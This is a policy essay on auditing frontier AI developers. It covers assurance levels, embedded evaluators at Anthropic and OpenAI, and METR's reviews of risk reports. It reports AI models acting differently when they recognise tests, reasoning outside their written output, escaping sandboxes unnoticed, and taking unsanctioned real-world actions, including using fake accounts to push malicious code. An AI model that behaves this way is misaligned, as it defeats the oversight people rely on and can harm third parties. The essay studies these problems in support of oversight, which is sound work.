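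An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as its intermediate reasoning, and "white-box" access includes the weights and training data. Auditors may also need a version of the model without safeguards, because refusing a dangerous request does not show whether the model could carry it out.

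Brundage and colleagues list many other sources, including compute logs, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. They combine these into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an outsider can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
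| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, compute records, samples of logs, interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
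| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to be practical by mid-2026. They judged levels 3 and 4 "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They thought heavy investment might make level 3 ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates.

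This is a serious problem for the draft clause, which asks for a complete list of training runs. Auditors working below level 3 can't expect to discover a missing run, and at level 2 they assume the company is not trying to deceive them. For now, the list would depend on the developer's honesty, backed by fines and the chance that an employee reports an omission. The clause is still worth having, because it is much easier to punish a developer for a false entry in a required record than for saying nothing.

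### Auditors on the payroll

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should also audit themselves. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. Listed companies and banks normally have one. Schuett's reasons are that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

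Gomez and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. They suggest an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and audits different subjects on different schedules. Findings about a model become outdated quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards, while findings about who can approve a release last longer and cost less to produce.

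Senior managers can capture an internal audit team, as Schuett acknowledges, and its reviews slow other staff down. Its dated reports would still be useful to a regulator, because the people who write them can see almost everything. Rio Tinto was able to withhold its internal reviews of Oyu Tolgoi, so an AI audit clause should give the regulator a right to internal audit reports. Auditors may write less frankly, however, if they know officials will read their work.

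### Secrets, security and staff time

Developers can fairly say that their records are more sensitive than an oil company's. A rival would learn little from an invoice for steel pipe, but a list of data sources and failed experiments could save it months of work. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors who work for several developers might also carry ideas from one developer to another, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some material.

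These objections justify limits on how auditors read the records, as they did in oil. Auditors could work in the developer's offices or on its devices, sign confidentiality agreements and accept liability for leaks. But the developer might see the auditors' test questions if they work on its machines. Sealed computing environments could protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

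The burden of an audit is mostly the staff time it takes. A large developer can easily afford a $1m audit, but the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones building the next model. The Commission lets companies reduce this burden by following the code of practice, since those that do can expect fewer requests for information than those that choose their own way of complying.

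### Who wins if nothing happens?

Choosing the expert in advance would avoid a delay like Guyana's. The clause must also specify what happens in the meantime. In Kenya, the company's books counted as correct if officials did nothing. That rule may be tolerable when only money is at stake, but it is risky when nobody has properly tested the model.

Suppose the developer in the example publishes its generated data and reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor finds that some of the data is still private and puts the total at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the draft, the developer must run the tests and file the reports required at the higher figure until the expert decides. If the expert sides with the developer, it will have spent money on some unnecessary tests. Automatically barring the developer from using its model during the dispute would be much harsher, and officials could use the bar to win disputes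 in which their case was weak, as Tanzania could by withholding export permits. Suspension should require a separate decision based on evidence of danger.

The audit right also needs a default rule for missing records. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For compute, the auditor could assume that the chips ran at full speed on every day without a log. At that speed, 10,000 H100 chips perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days, so 12 days of missing logs would put a developer's model over the EU's threshold. A company that lost its logs by accident could offer electricity bills or cloud invoices as evidence instead.

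## What have outside evaluators working inside AI companies been able to see?

In autumn 2026 two frontier developers began letting outside evaluators into their offices before any law required it. These evaluators are separate organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

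Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses too much, because staff may have used the model for months by then, much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo hopes to embed its own evaluators in AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

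METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions.

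Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to read the material and report their conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. Its criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially.

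### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares three of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk across the company | Narrow redactions, no veto |
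| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their controls in training, testing or internal use | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Redactions and possible delays |
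| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Redactions; nothing about models used only internally |

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

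Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one internal-only model but can report those results only to OpenAI, including a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full text. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

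Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with something awkward to report may well decide not to approach Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages.

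OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. A narrow brief also has some merit, since six people can answer a specific question about one training run in a few months. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised.

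### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR published on 20 October shows how much an outsider can learn from documents alone. It covered one part of an August report by Anthropic on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" for models it had up to 15 July, while noting that the evidence might still support "very low".

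Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also argues that if some harmful tendency has gone undetected, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage.

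In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff described their work as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, without employee-like access, like oil auditors who have read a detailed cost statement but none of the invoices. Under the older terms for this review, Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

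METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability is a weaker reason for reassurance with each new model, and Anthropic has released several since July. METR's verdict can therefore go out of date in a way that an auditor's approval of a 2017 drilling invoice does not.

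Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR and Anthropic gave the same rating but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it, and a regulator who recorded only the rating would miss this.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report, and after reading them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even though Anthropic had published nothing false.

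Anthropic had itself acknowledged that its models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. The report also has a section on the important limitations of Anthropic's monitoring of internal use. Anthropic's account and METR's are therefore closer than the harsh phrase about adequacy implies. They differ mainly on how much confidence the remaining evidence deserves.

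METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. The miscount was easy to prove, like the ledger errors that ExxonMobil corrected in Guyana, but a judgment about a model's aims is much harder to check.

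### What deeper access added

METR had much more information in November, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received the private risk report and extensive other internal data. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

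The public sentence was accurate, and so was Anthropic's private caution that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader who sees "not yet" probably imagines a figure further below two than 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

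Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so it would have been useful for others to examine it too.

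As with oil companies' geological data, this is a better reason to keep the evidence from the public than from officials bound to secrecy. But none of the published terms gives a government the right to read the full version.

Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal problems by itself. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. That search had missed a set of test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling files for METR, and then found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic later scanned 481 million records, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious.

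The company found the fourth incident itself, but it might have taken longer without METR's request. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system directly, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that this pilot uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The agreements OpenAI signed in November are too recent to judge by their results.

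### Ore does not react to an assay

Testing a model is like assaying ore for gold, except that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in one test the model considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The same Chinese news report says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen the same tendency in its newer models.

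The 96 per cent figure comes from one test of one model. It measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was sure or changed its behaviour because of it. Even so, it is a problem for anyone using a test to predict what happens in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks when it suspects nothing, and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test runs, the regulator will observe misbehaviour in:

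(96% × 1%) + (4% × 10%) = 1.36% of runs

If the model suspects nothing in ordinary work, the true rate there is 10 per cent, more than seven times what the test found. The regulator could look only at the unsuspicious runs, but 1,000 tests would yield just 40 of them, so getting 1,000 would take 25,000 tests. If the model is equally suspicious in ordinary work, the test result is accurate, but the model's good behaviour depends on a mistaken suspicion, which it might lose.

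To sort the runs this way, the regulator would have to know what the model suspected, and the usual way to find out is to read its written reasoning. That method is getting less reliable. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

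AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI had switched off its safeguards for the test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the trend as a problem for oversight in general, but AISI still considers monitoring useful.

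Legal powers don't stop a model from recognising a test. The European Commission can prevent a developer from logging the Commission's tests, which hides the questions from the company, but the model still sees them. Officials could make their tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. They could also examine records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. Apollo plans to look at internal use at OpenAI partly for this reason, but a regulator confined to its own laboratory would have no such records.

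### How realistic can a test be?

AISI's experience shows why a tester might hesitate to make tests more realistic. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer leaves the internet connected by default.

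Testing a model on a simulated internet is safer than using the real one, but the model can probably detect the test more easily because the simulation has gaps. A mining inspector doesn't have to trade safety against realism, since taking a more representative sample of ore harms nobody.

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in this exercise, but they disagree about why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two competing explanations, that Anthropic's training has improved or that newer models are more aware of being evaluated. Running the same test again is unlikely to settle the question, since the two institutions have already looked at closely related evidence and still disagree.

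### An umpire sample of a model

A sealed copy of a model, as in the draft audit clause, would serve part of the purpose of Tanzania's umpire samples by showing that everyone had tested the same version. The umpire would also need the instructions the model received, the tools it could use, the state of its safeguards and the test environment, because changing any of these can affect the result.

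Even under identical conditions, the umpire should not expect the same result, because a model's responses usually vary from one run to the next. If Mythos 5's true rate of unsanctioned actions was 9 in 43, an umpire who repeated the 43 runs would find such actions in between 4 and 14 of them about 95 per cent of the time, so a count of 5 would not show that AISI had been wrong. The parties would need to agree beforehand how many runs to do and how large a difference would count as a disagreement.

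Evaluation awareness is harder to allow for. If the umpire's environment looks more artificial than the regulator's, the model may behave better in it, and the umpire's result will wrongly favour the developer. One remedy would be to run the same sealed model in both laboratories' environments. Another would be to give the model each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work. A large gap between the two sets of results would be evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finding no gap would prove little, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

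These suggestions are inferences from mining practice. They are compatible with the view of Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### Should the residents work for the government?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work among a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because bank supervisors act for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, while METR has only the authority that Anthropic grants and could withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company.

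A government version would post officials at a developer permanently, as Tanzania did at its large mines, and give them a statutory right to stay. They could read internal test results as staff produced them, attend the meetings where managers decide whether to deploy a model, and see how the company handles incidents. Their knowledge would stay current, whereas a one-off audit would be out of date by the next release. Unlike METR, they could also read evidence that the company wants to keep from competitors and report concerns to someone with the power to act on them.

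Governments could leave some of this work to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine auditing systems in other industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that look inside a model, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could handle security, company governance and tests that only prompt the model from outside. Private nonprofits now do much of the inside work that the paper would give to public bodies.

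The argument for leaving this work to the nonprofits is that they are already inside the companies and have the skills. METR has publicly called a host company's evidence inadequate, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in May, October and November. It could have agreed because the risk really was low or because evaluators were reluctant to contradict a company that gives them access. The published evidence is too thin to tell which.

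METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditing rules would probably disqualify people with such ties. Evaluators also have reasons besides friendship to keep the developer happy. Transluce, for example, expects a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, with terms still to be settled. Goodfire has reportedly turned down an approach from OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5bn.

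Evaluators on the public payroll would not have to worry about getting their contracts renewed, but officials who share an office with a company's staff for years can also come to adopt its views. Regulators could move them between developers every year or two, though the officials would then lose some of what they had learned. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods, and a public inspectorate would also need them to stop officials from going straight to a job at a company they had inspected.

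Finding enough people would be difficult under either arrangement. Anthropic has six METR evaluators. Posting six officials at each of five developers would take 30 people, nearly as many as the EU's whole evaluation unit, and Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. METR and Apollo are already spread across several companies. Developers also hire from the same small pool and can usually pay more than a ministry.

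Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, whoever does it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Guyana's auditors had a milder version of this problem. They had to decide for themselves what counted as a competitive price, but they could look up what other ships cost. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. That is hard to reconcile with a redaction right as broad as the one Anthropic used in November.
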